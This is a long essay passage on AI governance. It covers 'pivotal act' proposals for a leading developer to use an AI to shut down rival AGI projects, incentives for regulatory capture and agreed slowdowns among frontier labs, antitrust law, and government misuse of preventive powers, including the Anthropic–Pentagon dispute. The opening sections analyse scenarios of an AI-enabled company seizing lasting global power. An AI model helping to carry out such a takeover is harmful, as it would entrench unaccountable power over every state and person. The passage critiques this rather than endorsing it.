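Suppose the shutdown works, nobody is hurt, and the AI does exactly what the company asked. Engineers all over the world would still know how to build AI, and they could start again as soon as they had new chips. Governments would have seen a private company destroy valuable property on their territory. The company's own government might arrest its staff and take the AI for itself.

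Yudkowsky counts a shutdown as pivotal only if it suspends AGI development indefinitely. In 2022, when a reader raised the possibility of arrest, Yudkowsky answered that an AI able to destroy GPUs worldwide could probably also threaten other targets. But Yudkowsky couldn't see how a developer would realistically get into that position, and didn't know how to solve the political problem, though it looked easier than alignment.

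The company would therefore have to resist arrest, monitor chip factories and stop new projects for as long as the danger lasted. Christiano points out that the power needed to restrict computers in this way would also let the company dictate a new world order, and that existing states would be right to see this as a threat to their existence. A company that could ignore every army could also ignore courts and elections, so its power would be entrenched.

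### Promising to give the power back

The company could promise to step down once the world was safe, but after a successful pivotal act nobody could punish it for breaking that promise. People usually trust such promises because somebody can enforce them. Even if the company's leaders meant it, they might later change their minds or lose their positions to less scrupulous colleagues.

It is also unclear when the world would be safe. If other developers could resume work as soon as the company stepped down, its original reason for taking power would also be a reason for keeping it. Even a leader acting in good faith could therefore keep extending the emergency.

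A fixed end date for the shutdown, perhaps built into the AI's instructions, would help only if outsiders could verify the instructions and trust the AI to follow them. Sharing control with several governments beforehand would be a better safeguard, because the shutdown could not continue without their consent and the company would never hold the power alone. But the company would have to tell those governments in advance, and they might refuse. Its promise to end the shutdown becomes credible only as it gives up acting alone, which brings the plan close to Critch's pivotal process.

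A leading developer should not plan to shut down the others itself. The hardest case for this view is an emergency in which, for example, a rival is a day away from launching a clearly misaligned AI and no government can act in time. If the danger were real, holding back could be catastrophic, but a developer in a race would be tempted to see such emergencies too readily.

One of Critch's commenters suggested a contract in which developers would agree to stop their own AGI projects if whoever built the first AGI asked them to, and the winner would agree to treat them well in return. The winner would then need to consider force only against developers who refused to sign. The developers would have to sign early, because a company that already knew it would win would have less reason to offer good terms.

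## Do safety rules and agreed slowdowns protect the leading companies?

A contract in which developers promise to halt their projects would also protect each of them from competition by the others. Strict safety rules can appeal to a large company for a similar reason, if it can afford to comply and its challengers can't. These incentives don't show that the danger is invented, but they are a reason to examine what leading companies would gain when they ask for a slowdown.

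### Why a company might ask for regulation

The economist George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) is the classic account of regulatory capture. A government can do things for an industry that its firms cannot do themselves, above all keep newcomers out. Each large firm can gain a lot from a favourable rule, so it pays people to attend every hearing. Customers may lose more in total, but each loses too little to fight the rule. Stigler therefore expected industries to get the regulation they wanted. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let any new major airline start up since 1938.

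Regulatory capture can happen without bribery, because regulators learn about an industry from the people in it, who may also be their next employers. AI looks especially vulnerable, since few outsiders understand the newest models. But capture can end. In 1978, Congress opened the airline market to competition over the objections of most large airlines. The airlines had been protected for forty years, but they were not entrenched, because they could not stop Congress from ending that protection.

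A company can also gain from a rule that costs it money. Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained how in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983). Suppose a rule adds $1 to the leader's cost of serving each customer and $3 to the cost of its smaller competitors. If the competitors must raise their prices by $3 to survive, the leader can do the same and earn $2 more per customer. Its total profit can rise even if the higher price drives away some customers. So a company may sincerely complain about the expense of a safety rule and still profit from it.

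### Fixed costs and size thresholds

Many safety duties cost about the same whatever the size of the firm. If testing and documenting new models cost $20 million a year, a firm with revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.1% of its revenue on the work, while a firm with revenue of $50 million would spend 40% and probably close. Lawmakers can prevent this by exempting firms below a certain size. California's SB 53, for instance, reserves its heaviest duties for developers with revenue above $500 million.

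| Annual revenue | Cost if everyone must comply | Cost with a $500 million threshold |
|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| $600 million | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| $400 million | 5% | nothing |
| $50 million | 40% | nothing |

The threshold protects small firms but creates a jump in what a company owes when it crosses the line. A company with revenue of $499 million that sold another $2 million in services would owe $20 million. It might put off growing or sell itself to a larger company. Lawmakers could reduce the jump by phasing the duty in.

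Revenue is also a poor measure of danger. A lab with no product can train a frontier model with its investors' money, and a revenue threshold would exempt it however careless it was, while a compute threshold would cover it.

The 40% figure would be misleading for such a laboratory anyway. If it spends $1 billion a year on training, a duty that costs $20 million to meet adds only 2% to that. Delay is a bigger threat. If the laboratory spends $100 million a month, a three-month wait for approval costs it $300 million, and an established competitor can go on selling last year's model in the meantime. A legislature that wants to protect challengers at the frontier should therefore be more concerned with how quickly the regulator decides than with paperwork.

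Some safety rules can be met only by companies that keep their model weights private. A company that sells access to its model can watch for misuse and switch the model off, but a company that publishes the weights can do neither. A law that required every developer to monitor users and be able to shut down its models would therefore effectively ban open-weight frontier models, even if it didn't mention them. Closed companies would then no longer have to compete with free models similar to the ones they sell.

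The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* argues that the proposals of Anthropic's Dario Amodei would protect leading companies from competition. It compares them to an approval process for generic drugs that the makers of the original drugs designed to be too expensive for any generic to reach the market. The comparison leaves out that published model weights, unlike drugs, cannot be recalled. This is a real safety problem, though also a convenient one for Anthropic.

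### Evidence from other industries

The most studied recent example of a rule that may have favoured large technology companies is the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, which took effect in May 2018. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked which outside vendors, such as advertising and analytics firms, more than 27,000 leading websites used. A week after enforcement began, the websites' use of vendors for EU visitors had fallen by 15%. They were more likely to drop small vendors than large ones, so concentration in the vendor market rose by 17%, with Google and Facebook gaining share.

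By the end of 2018, the overall changes had faded, though the effect lasted among advertising vendors, the group regulators scrutinized most. This gives some support to both sides, because the largest firms gained quickly but kept the gain for less than a year in most of the market.

Rebecca Janßen and colleagues found a more lasting loss in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022). They used data on 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019 to estimate that the law drove out about a third of the available apps. The number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Having fewer apps doesn't necessarily make a market more concentrated, but fewer new apps means fewer potential challengers to established companies.

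The GDPR applies to businesses of almost every size, so these studies are a better guide to AI rules without a threshold than to a law like SB 53. Regulation also does not always hold newcomers back. *Is Regulation to Blame for the Decline in American Entrepreneurship?* (2018), by Nathan Goldschlag and Alex Tabarrok, used the text of US federal regulations to measure how heavily each industry was regulated, then compared this with the rates at which new firms appeared and jobs moved between firms. It found that rising regulation could not explain why both rates had declined. The finding is more persuasive because Tabarrok is usually a critic of regulation. But a measure based on the amount of text treats a rule that shuts out newcomers much like one that restrains incumbents, and the two effects could cancel out.

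A 1984 US law opened the drug market to more competitors by allowing makers of generics to prove that their product was equivalent to the original instead of repeating its clinical trials. The Congressional Budget Office reported in 1998 that generics had grown from 19% of prescription drugs sold in 1984 to 43% in 1996. Other changes helped, including state laws that let pharmacists substitute generics, but the market became more competitive while the safety requirement remained. An AI regulator could similarly let a small company that adapts an approved model rely on the original developer's tests. The company would still have to repeat some of them, because adapting a model can remove its safeguards.

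### The argument over licensing

The question matters most for licensing, because companies would need a licence to compete. In their GPT-4-era essay *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, Narayanan and Kapoor make two arguments against it.

First, they expect licensing to fail. Malicious developers would ignore it, so governments would have to monitor data centres, and do so more intrusively as training became cheaper. The cost of training an image classifier to a fixed standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. Training Falcon, then one of the best open models, took two months on 384 chips, at an estimated cost of less than $1 million. A licensing system would gain a few years at most.

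Narayanan and Kapoor also think that control of advanced models by a few companies would do harm while it lasted. If thousands of products depend on one model, a security flaw in it affects them all. If every employer screens applicants with the same model, someone it rejects may be unable to find work anywhere. A few companies would decide what chatbots may discuss, and could dismiss their critics as outsiders who lack expertise. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather have many companies, academics and non-profits build and examine advanced models.

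The harms remain plausible, but the argument about cost only partly holds up now. Matching an old model keeps getting cheaper, but building the best one has become far more expensive. By Barnett's figures, frontier training now takes roughly 26 to 260 times as many chips as Falcon did, which makes the leading projects easier to find. Someone who thinks safety research mainly needs time could also support licensing while accepting that it would gain only a few years.

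In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, argued that governments should regulate how AI models are used, not the models themselves. He argued that a developer can no more guarantee that a general-purpose model will be used safely than a pen maker can guarantee what people write. If governments restrict models to a few approved organisations, in his view, those organisations will have enormous power over everyone else, and the people who most want power will compete to control them. He added that openness lets far more people look for dangers and build defences.

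Howard's argument is strongest where defenders can act as fast as attackers, as they sometimes can in computer security. It is weaker for biological weapons, because a vaccine takes months to make and distribute even if everyone has the same model. Regulating uses is also a form of reactive containment, so it does little about irreparable harm.

How much licensing would harm competition depends on how much competition there would be without it. Some economists think AI is a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) rejects this conclusion but sets out the reasons for it. An AI model, like a railway, is expensive to build but cheap to use. Users also supply data that improve the model, which attracts more users, and there are already few frontier companies.

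Railways are a poor comparison in at least one respect, because track lasts for decades while a frontier model is out of date within months. The leader therefore has to keep paying the fixed cost, and a challenger can enter with the next generation. Serving customers who run AI agents all day can also be expensive. If AI were a natural monopoly anyway, a licence would do little extra damage and might at least put the winner under supervision, but a careless licensing law could create a monopoly that would not otherwise exist.

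### The call for a slowdown

These arguments were mostly hypothetical until the leading companies asked to slow down together. In June 2026, Amodei wanted the government to require tests for cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, Axios reported. In August, David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the offices where Americans apply for driving licences. Fortune (2026) describes the quarrel that followed.

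On 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) summarises Amodei's three proposals. Every frontier company would admit outside evaluators with access like that of employees, the companies in democratic countries would commit to a common system of regulation, and there would be an understanding with China. Amodei also wrote that government mediation would help, and that the companies would need a narrow antitrust waiver for some conversations about safety.

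According to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, Sam Altman said two days after the essay that OpenAI did not intend to wait for a waiver or for legislation. Stan adds that a day later OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The same day, OpenAI said the three companies were creating a standards body (*OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, The Straits Times, 2026). Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI also builds frontier models, had welcomed Amodei's proposal too.

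On 18 September, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, they allege that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly, so that customers get less for their money. They want an injunction and triple damages. They do not claim that the safety concerns are fake. They have no leaked emails, but argue that the companies' leaders made the agreement in public, with Amodei's essay as the offer and Altman's response as the acceptance. They also cite the request for a waiver as evidence that Amodei knew the plan might be illegal. At the beginning of October the case was still at an early stage, with no class certified (Levine, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*).

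The Trump administration dismissed the companies' request for an antitrust exemption as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for more regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Law360 describes the exemption the companies sought from Congress and regulators as broad, whereas Amodei had called for a narrow one. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse, but also proposes a way to structure safety talks.

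By 28 September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were also reportedly planning their own Standards Authority for Frontier AI, modelled on FINRA, the private body that oversees American stockbrokers. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) gives this name and notes that the labs had first wanted federal oversight. Stockbrokers who deal with the public have to join FINRA by law, and a federal agency approves its rules and hears appeals from members FINRA has punished. Without similar legislation, a body founded by three AI companies could not bind a developer that stayed out or offer an independent appeal to one it treated unfairly.

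Londoño (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes the companies' joint commitment with the White House as a path to self-regulation, but the commitment is voluntary and does not change antitrust law either. The capability limits that Altman and Brockman proposed in November, possibly measured by how well a model predicts text, would raise the same legal question, because they too would be an agreement among competitors about what each may build.

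### A safety standard or a limit on output

The main US antitrust statute, the Sherman Act, forbids agreements in restraint of trade. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that courts judge most agreements between competitors under a "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. Courts condemn a few kinds of agreement without considering any justification, and an agreement to limit output is a standard example.

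A safety standard usually falls under the more forgiving rule. If developers agree that every model should pass a certain test before release, they can still compete to pass it first, and customers learn which products to trust. Under an agreement not to release better models before June, by contrast, the fastest company gains nothing from being fast. But a test so hard that no model can pass it becomes a pause, with the same effect as a limit on output.

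Safety would be a weak defence of the limit. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' association that had banned competitive bidding on the ground that cheap engineering endangered the public. The Court refused to consider whether competition was too dangerous, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI companies, since the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought anything from them. But companies that relied on this would risk triple damages and years of litigation.

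Felstead also shows that the legal risk of a pause depends on its design. He discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops working on it, and other developers pause work on similar models until someone finds a remedy. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little legal risk. The risk is high if all the companies sign a contract with one another, and intermediate if each signs separately with the same auditor. The features that would make a pause work, such as firm commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating, would also help a plaintiff prove that a cartel exists.

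This is a problem for the plaintiffs in *Buist*, who have to show an agreement. The Supreme Court held in 2007 that similar behaviour by competitors is not enough to suggest one. Public statements by Amodei and Altman show that they liked the same idea. Lehane's remark shows that the companies were talking, but talks about a standards body need not include a promise to slow down. It is also unclear whether anyone did slow down, since METR's later estimates still showed capabilities improving rapidly. The suit currently looks weak, though internal documents could strengthen it.

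Companies may legally ask the government to impose restrictions that they could not legally agree on among themselves. The Supreme Court ruled in 1961 that railways had not broken the Sherman Act by campaigning together for laws that would hurt truckers, even though the railways wanted to destroy competition. The plaintiffs in *Buist* accept this distinction and do not object to the companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency to regulate AI, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Felstead would prefer Congress to require developers to stop when their models reach specified capabilities, since obeying a law is not a conspiracy. That would settle the antitrust problem, but the companies would help to write the law, which would bring back the problem Stigler described.

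Influencing a private standards body doesn't have the same protection as lobbying. In the 1980s, makers of steel conduit, the piping that protects electrical wires, wanted to keep a plastic competitor out of an influential fire-safety code, saying they were worried about fire. Steel companies recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote at its annual meeting, where the plastic conduit lost by 394 votes to 390. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled that the steel company that had organised the vote did not have the immunity that lobbyists have. A Standards Authority for Frontier AI could face the same kind of suit if its founders outvoted a challenger.

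Some joint safety work needs no antitrust waiver. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing law leaves more room for such work than the companies' request implies. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, is more worried that fear of an investigation deters even useful cooperation, such as joint testing. Both can be right, since a cautious lawyer may advise against work a court would allow.

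### What the proposed exemption would allow

Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff introduced a bill with an antitrust exemption, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), in July, before Amodei's essay. Representative Bob Latta had offered a similar exemption in an *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, for the House's annual defence bill. Senators had also secured a narrow exemption in the defence bill at one stage, according to Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. Congress had enacted none of these proposals when the *Buist* plaintiffs sued in September.

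The announcement *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026) presents the bill mainly as a defence against Chinese espionage and quotes supporters including Google. It does not mention agreed slowdowns, but the bill would exempt agreements to delay or limit the training, release or use of AI if their only purpose was to reduce certain security risks. These include weapons development, model theft, loss of human control and dangerous self-improvement.

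The conditions are fairly strict. The companies would have to notify the Justice Department in writing before they began. If someone sued, they would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and that no more than an insubstantial part of the agreement served another purpose. A company that would save billions by slowing down might find that hard to prove. The Attorney General could also ask a court to stop an agreement that was likely to increase the overall risk.

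The bill still has gaps. Companies must give notice of an agreement but need not wait for an answer. The notice would be secret, so a developer harmed by an agreement might not know it existed. The bill's explicit ban on price-fixing, boycotts and dividing up the market covers information sharing but not agreements to delay or limit AI. The bill also doesn't confine those agreements to the signatories' own models, so a developer and a cloud company might claim that it lets them deny chips to a third company whose project they consider dangerous. A court could well reject that claim, but if it didn't, the bill would let private companies enforce limits on others. Congress could prevent this with a short amendment.

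### The companies' reply

In response to the charge of regulatory capture, Amodei has said that libertarians in Silicon Valley think regulation favors incumbents, other people think it restrains corporate power, and who is right depends on the regulation. He told critics that Anthropic tries to design proposals that slow down the frontier companies and help smaller ones, citing SB 53's exemption for smaller firms and tests that are more demanding for frontier models than for weaker ones. Under Anthropic's preferred version of pacing, only the very best models would face limits, and companies that were catching up could continue. Lawfare also notes that he has repeatedly asked legislators to spare small companies.

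One kind of proposal, a ceiling on capability, would be a poor way for a leading company to protect its profits. Once the ceiling has let the followers catch up, every company sells a similar product and has to compete on price.

An agreement among the leading companies to slow down at the same rate can make them richer. Suppose four companies each spend $10 billion a year on training, mostly to take customers from one another. If they all halve their spending and keep the same customers, each saves $5 billion a year. The agreement binds only the leaders, so they would lose money only if a company outside it could catch up. If the leaders also ask for limits on open-weight models and chip exports, those limits may be justified on their own merits, but combined with an agreed slowdown they would remove the competitors who could catch up.

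Karpf believes Amodei is sincere but thinks all his proposals benefit Anthropic. The company was ahead and preparing to sell shares to the public. It was asking the government to require testing and auditing practices that it had already adopted, so the rule would cost it little and its competitors more. Karpf also expects embedded evaluators to be either paid by the industry or paid so much less than the people they check that they end up applying for jobs in the industry. The worry about evaluators is fair, but the complaint about existing practices is weaker, since critics would object at least as loudly if a company recommended rules it did not follow.

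A proposal can benefit its sponsor and still be right. The economist Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) took its title from laws against selling alcohol on Sundays, which churches supported on principle and illegal sellers supported for profit. When DuPont came out in favour of international limits on CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, in 1986, it was their largest maker and was well placed to sell the substitutes. The damage was real regardless of DuPont's interest, and the limits worked. A sponsor's interest does justify a closer look at a proposal's details, which can give the sponsor an advantage that safety doesn't require.

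### How to tell a self-serving proposal

The best way to check whether a company supports a rule only for safety would be to offer it two rules that reduce the danger equally but affect its competitors differently. For example, a government laboratory could test models for free, or each developer could pay a private auditor $20 million for the same tests. A company that cares only about safety should accept either rule. If a company lobbies hard for the expensive one, it should have to explain what the extra spending achieves.

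The companies' accounts and share prices would provide other evidence. If the companies slow down, their accounts should eventually show whether they spent the savings on safety research or kept them. If a rule would hurt the leaders, their share prices ought to fall when it becomes more likely to pass, and their challengers' share prices ought to rise. The share-price test is rough, since many of these companies are private and Google's parent company earns most of its money from other businesses.

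Ferguson's suspicion can be tested in a similar way. A company can consistently want both a binding law and an exemption that lets it cooperate until the law arrives. But if it obtained the exemption and then lost interest in the law, that would confirm the suspicion. Lawmakers could guard against this by making the exemption expire after a year or two, so that companies would still need the law.

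It also helps to look at what a company does when it would lose something by showing restraint. In March 2023, an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the largest models. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused. Elon Musk, one of the signers, announced a new AI company within four months.

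## Could a government use the power against critics and disfavoured companies?

A company that wants to use a safety rule against its rivals must first persuade a government to adopt the rule. Officials who can already stop developers can skip that step, and they may have their own reasons to stop a particular one, such as that its founder criticised the president, refused a government contract or gave money to the opposition.

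A government's abuse of a preventive power is unusually hard to detect. A prosecutor has to prove that somebody committed a crime, whereas an enforcer only has to find a catastrophe likely enough to justify acting. If the law lets the enforcer stop any project that poses an "unacceptable risk", the enforcer can decide which risks are acceptable. Almost any frontier model could fail such a standard, because nobody knows how to prove that one is safe.

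Suppose an agency stops ten projects, nine because its scientists are worried and one because the minister dislikes the founder. None of the ten causes a disaster, so the tenth order looks as successful as the other nine. The founder could demand to see the evidence, but the agency might keep it secret, perhaps with good reason, since a file explaining how a model helps people make a virus would itself be dangerous. Judges know this, and they know the agency understands weapons better than they do, so they tend to defer to officials who invoke national security.

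### What governments do with emergency powers

No government has held a preventive power over AI long enough to provide useful statistics. The nearest equivalent with many cases is the state of emergency, which gives a government extra powers to deal with a crisis. The economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt found that about nine in ten constitutions provide for one, and that at least 137 countries declared one between 1985 and 2014.

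In *Emergencies: On the Misuse of Government Powers* (2022), Bjørnskov and Voigt examined whether constitutional emergency provisions help countries cope with natural disasters. For disasters of similar severity, more people died in countries whose constitutions gave the executive more extra power in an emergency, especially where emergencies were easy to declare. Bjørnskov and Voigt had not expected this, and they think the most plausible explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext for expanding their power. The evidence is indirect, because a death toll doesn't measure abuse, and a badly run country might both adopt such a constitution and handle disasters poorly.

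In *Autocratization by Decree* (2021), Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that a democracy was 75% more likely to decline under a state of emergency. If the risk in an ordinary year were 4%, it would rise to 7%. Some of the increase may come from the crises themselves, or from leaders who would have attacked the courts and the press anyway.

The V-Dem Institute, which measures democracy around the world, reported in *Autocratization Turns Viral* (2021) that most democracies had kept their COVID-19 emergency measures within international norms, while nine had committed major violations and 23 moderate ones. Nobody can count exactly how often officials use a power beyond its purpose, because that would require knowing their motives, but such abuse is clearly neither universal nor rare.

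These findings suggest that a power over AI would be most dangerous if an official could gain authority by declaring a danger. The risk is in one respect worse with AI than with a flood, because floodwater eventually goes down, while an enforcer could plausibly maintain that AI was dangerous for as long as anyone knew how to build it.

### Encryption and secret inventions

The United States has also tried to stop knowledge from spreading before anyone could misuse it. In 1992, Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, asked the State Department whether he could publish an encryption program he had written. Officials classified the program as a munition, so he needed an export licence to post it online. For a time, they applied the same rule to his academic paper about it. They reasonably feared that strong encryption could hide the messages of terrorists and hostile states from American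 intelligence agencies.

Bernstein sued in 1995. A district judge ruled that computer source code was speech, and in May 1999 a federal appeals panel agreed by two votes to one that the licensing system was unconstitutional. The panel objected that officials had "boundless discretion" and applicants lacked adequate procedural safeguards. The appeals court then withdrew the opinion so more judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules in January 2000 and the rehearing never took place. In 2003, a judge dismissed what remained of the case after the government said it would not enforce the rules against Bernstein.

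He had won in practice, eleven years after his first request, but had set no binding precedent. The rules had led American companies to sell weakened encryption abroad, and in 1995 a French student broke one such version in eight days. Police forces still complain about strong encryption, but banks and shops now depend on it, and letting it spread seems to have done much less harm than a lasting ban would have.

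The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 requires the patent office to order an inventor to keep an invention secret if a defence agency concludes that publishing the patent application would harm national security. The order lasts a year, but the agency can renew it indefinitely, and an inventor who ignores it can go to prison. About 6,000 orders have been in force in recent years, many of them on inventions the government paid for.

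In 1978, the computer scientist George Davida received a secrecy order for an encryption device, and Carl Nicolai and his partners received one for a voice scrambler. They went to the press, and the government lifted both orders within months. Those two orders were probably mistakes, but they are little evidence about the rest. Inventors who obey can't tell outsiders what their orders cover, so outsiders can't judge how many of the 6,000 orders are justified. If an enforcer stopped AI projects by secret order, the public would be equally unable to judge whether it was right to do so.

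### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The closest AI case began as a contract disagreement. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon had given the company a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon asked Anthropic in autumn 2025 to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. The company did not think Claude was reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and it thought AI enabled forms of surveillance that existing law did not address.

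On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without restrictions. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to force it to comply. He was threatening to treat Anthropic as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

Dario Amodei refused. On 27 February, President Trump called Anthropic's staff "Leftwing nut jobs" and ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The formal designation followed on 3 March. Parloff (2026), in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, calls the designation unprecedented.

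Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, set out the justification in a four-page memo. He argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation, that the company wanted a say in operational decisions, and that it had become increasingly hostile in the press. The complaint about the press is a poor basis for a security measure, but an army has reason to worry about a supplier that might refuse to cooperate in a crisis. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes this case for the America First Policy Institute, which supports the Pentagon's position, and argues that a supplier creates uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology.

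Anthropic replied that once it had delivered a model, it could not enter the Pentagon's systems, see what users typed, or alter or shut down the model. Its restrictions existed only in the contract, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so the dispute went to two courts. *DOJ to Appeal Court Order Halting Trump's Ban on Anthropic AI* (Tillman, 2026) reports that Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March, writing that they appeared "designed to punish" Anthropic. On 27 August, Lin ruled for the company on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it a hearing beforehand and broken the statute. Nobody disputed that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, but the statute allowed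 it to exclude a company only from certain sensitive systems. It did not authorise Hegseth to forbid contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

The government's own conduct hurt its case. By August, its lawyers had retreated from the claim that Anthropic had a back door into its models and conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models whose workings nobody fully understands. The day after the formal designation, Michael had written to Amodei about the contract, "I think we are very close here." The administration later discussed working with Anthropic on its model Mythos.

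The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, was more sympathetic to the government, and on 8 April it declined to suspend the designation under the second law while it considered the case. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces part of the order, in which the judges trace the designation to Anthropic's refusal. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with the military during a war. Anthropic had presented evidence that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars.

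At the hearing in May, two of the three judges questioned whether they could second-guess Hegseth and suggested that AI's unpredictability might justify the designation. The third, Karen LeCraft Henderson, called it "a spectacular overreach", as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported. On 25 September, the court ruled against Anthropic two to one. The majority found that the Pentagon had "ample support" for its conclusion, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

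The judges disagreed mainly about whether a supply-chain risk required bad intent. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade association that had filed a brief supporting Anthropic, explains their reasoning. The law covers suppliers who might "manipulate" a system so as to "deny" its use. The majority gave these words their neutral dictionary meanings, so what mattered was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". Judge Henderson thought Congress had been concerned with deception and sabotage. She warned that, on the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk merely by being willing and able to enforce contract terms that the Pentagon considers unreasonable.

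Anthropic has so far defeated the designation under one law but not the other. On 13 October, it asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected in late November that the court would agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026) notes that a defence bill before Congress in July would have barred the Pentagon from designating an American company for refusing contract terms.

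### From a supplier to a safety risk

Excluding a supplier is much milder than stopping a developer. Anthropic could still train models and sell them to everyone else, and it released several new ones during the dispute. The case therefore doesn't show that officials would shut down a laboratory out of spite, or that judges would let them.

Such a power can be useful as a threat. Hegseth threatened Anthropic with a designation to press it to sign, and he announced the penalty before his department had written down its reasons. An official who could halt training would have a far stronger threat, and most companies would probably give in without going to court, leaving no rulings to study.

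In this dispute, the government penalised a company for being more cautious than the government wanted, whereas the usual worry is that developers will be reckless. A safety agency should penalise companies for being too reckless, but the same president might choose the head of that agency.

Henderson's solution would not work for a safety law. A careless developer may have good intentions, so an enforcer that could act only against malicious developers would miss the main danger. A safety law would have to judge developers by what they do, as the D.C. Circuit's majority did, and limit officials in some other way, such as by requiring specific test results. A general finding that AI is unpredictable would not limit officials, because it applies to every frontier developer.

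The government restricted Fable 5 in June, while both cases were pending. The order may have been a sound response to a real security flaw, but it followed months of conflict between the administration and the company, so outsiders had little basis for judging whether it was motivated by caution or hostility. If the government later issues a well-founded warning about a disfavoured developer, many people may dismiss it as another attack, making them more likely to miss a real threat.

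### Who else could be caught

A large company can afford lawyers and attract outside support. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in support of Anthropic, and so did 149 former judges. A graduate student whose findings were inconvenient to the government would struggle to get that much help.

Even an honest enforcer would have reasons to suppress some research. Suppose someone finds a way to train a frontier model with a tenth of the usual computation. If they published the method, developers could build a model that used to require 10²⁵ operations while staying near a legal limit of 10²⁴. The enforcer would then have a safety reason to suppress a mathematics paper. It would have a similar reason to suppress a paper showing how to remove the safeguards from an approved model, and that paper might also embarrass the officials who approved the model. Scientists could also become cautious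 about whole subjects if they didn't know what they were allowed to publish.

Nobody can recall a published model, so an enforcer that wanted to stop an open-source project would have to act before publication, when American courts usually protect speech most strongly. But the 1999 Bernstein opinion extended this protection only to source code that programmers use to express ideas to one another, and the court later withdrew the opinion. Model weights are billions of numbers that no one reads, so judges might protect them less. In January 2025, the Commerce Department introduced export controls on the weights of the most powerful closed models but exempted published weights. Four months later, it announced that it would rescind the rule.

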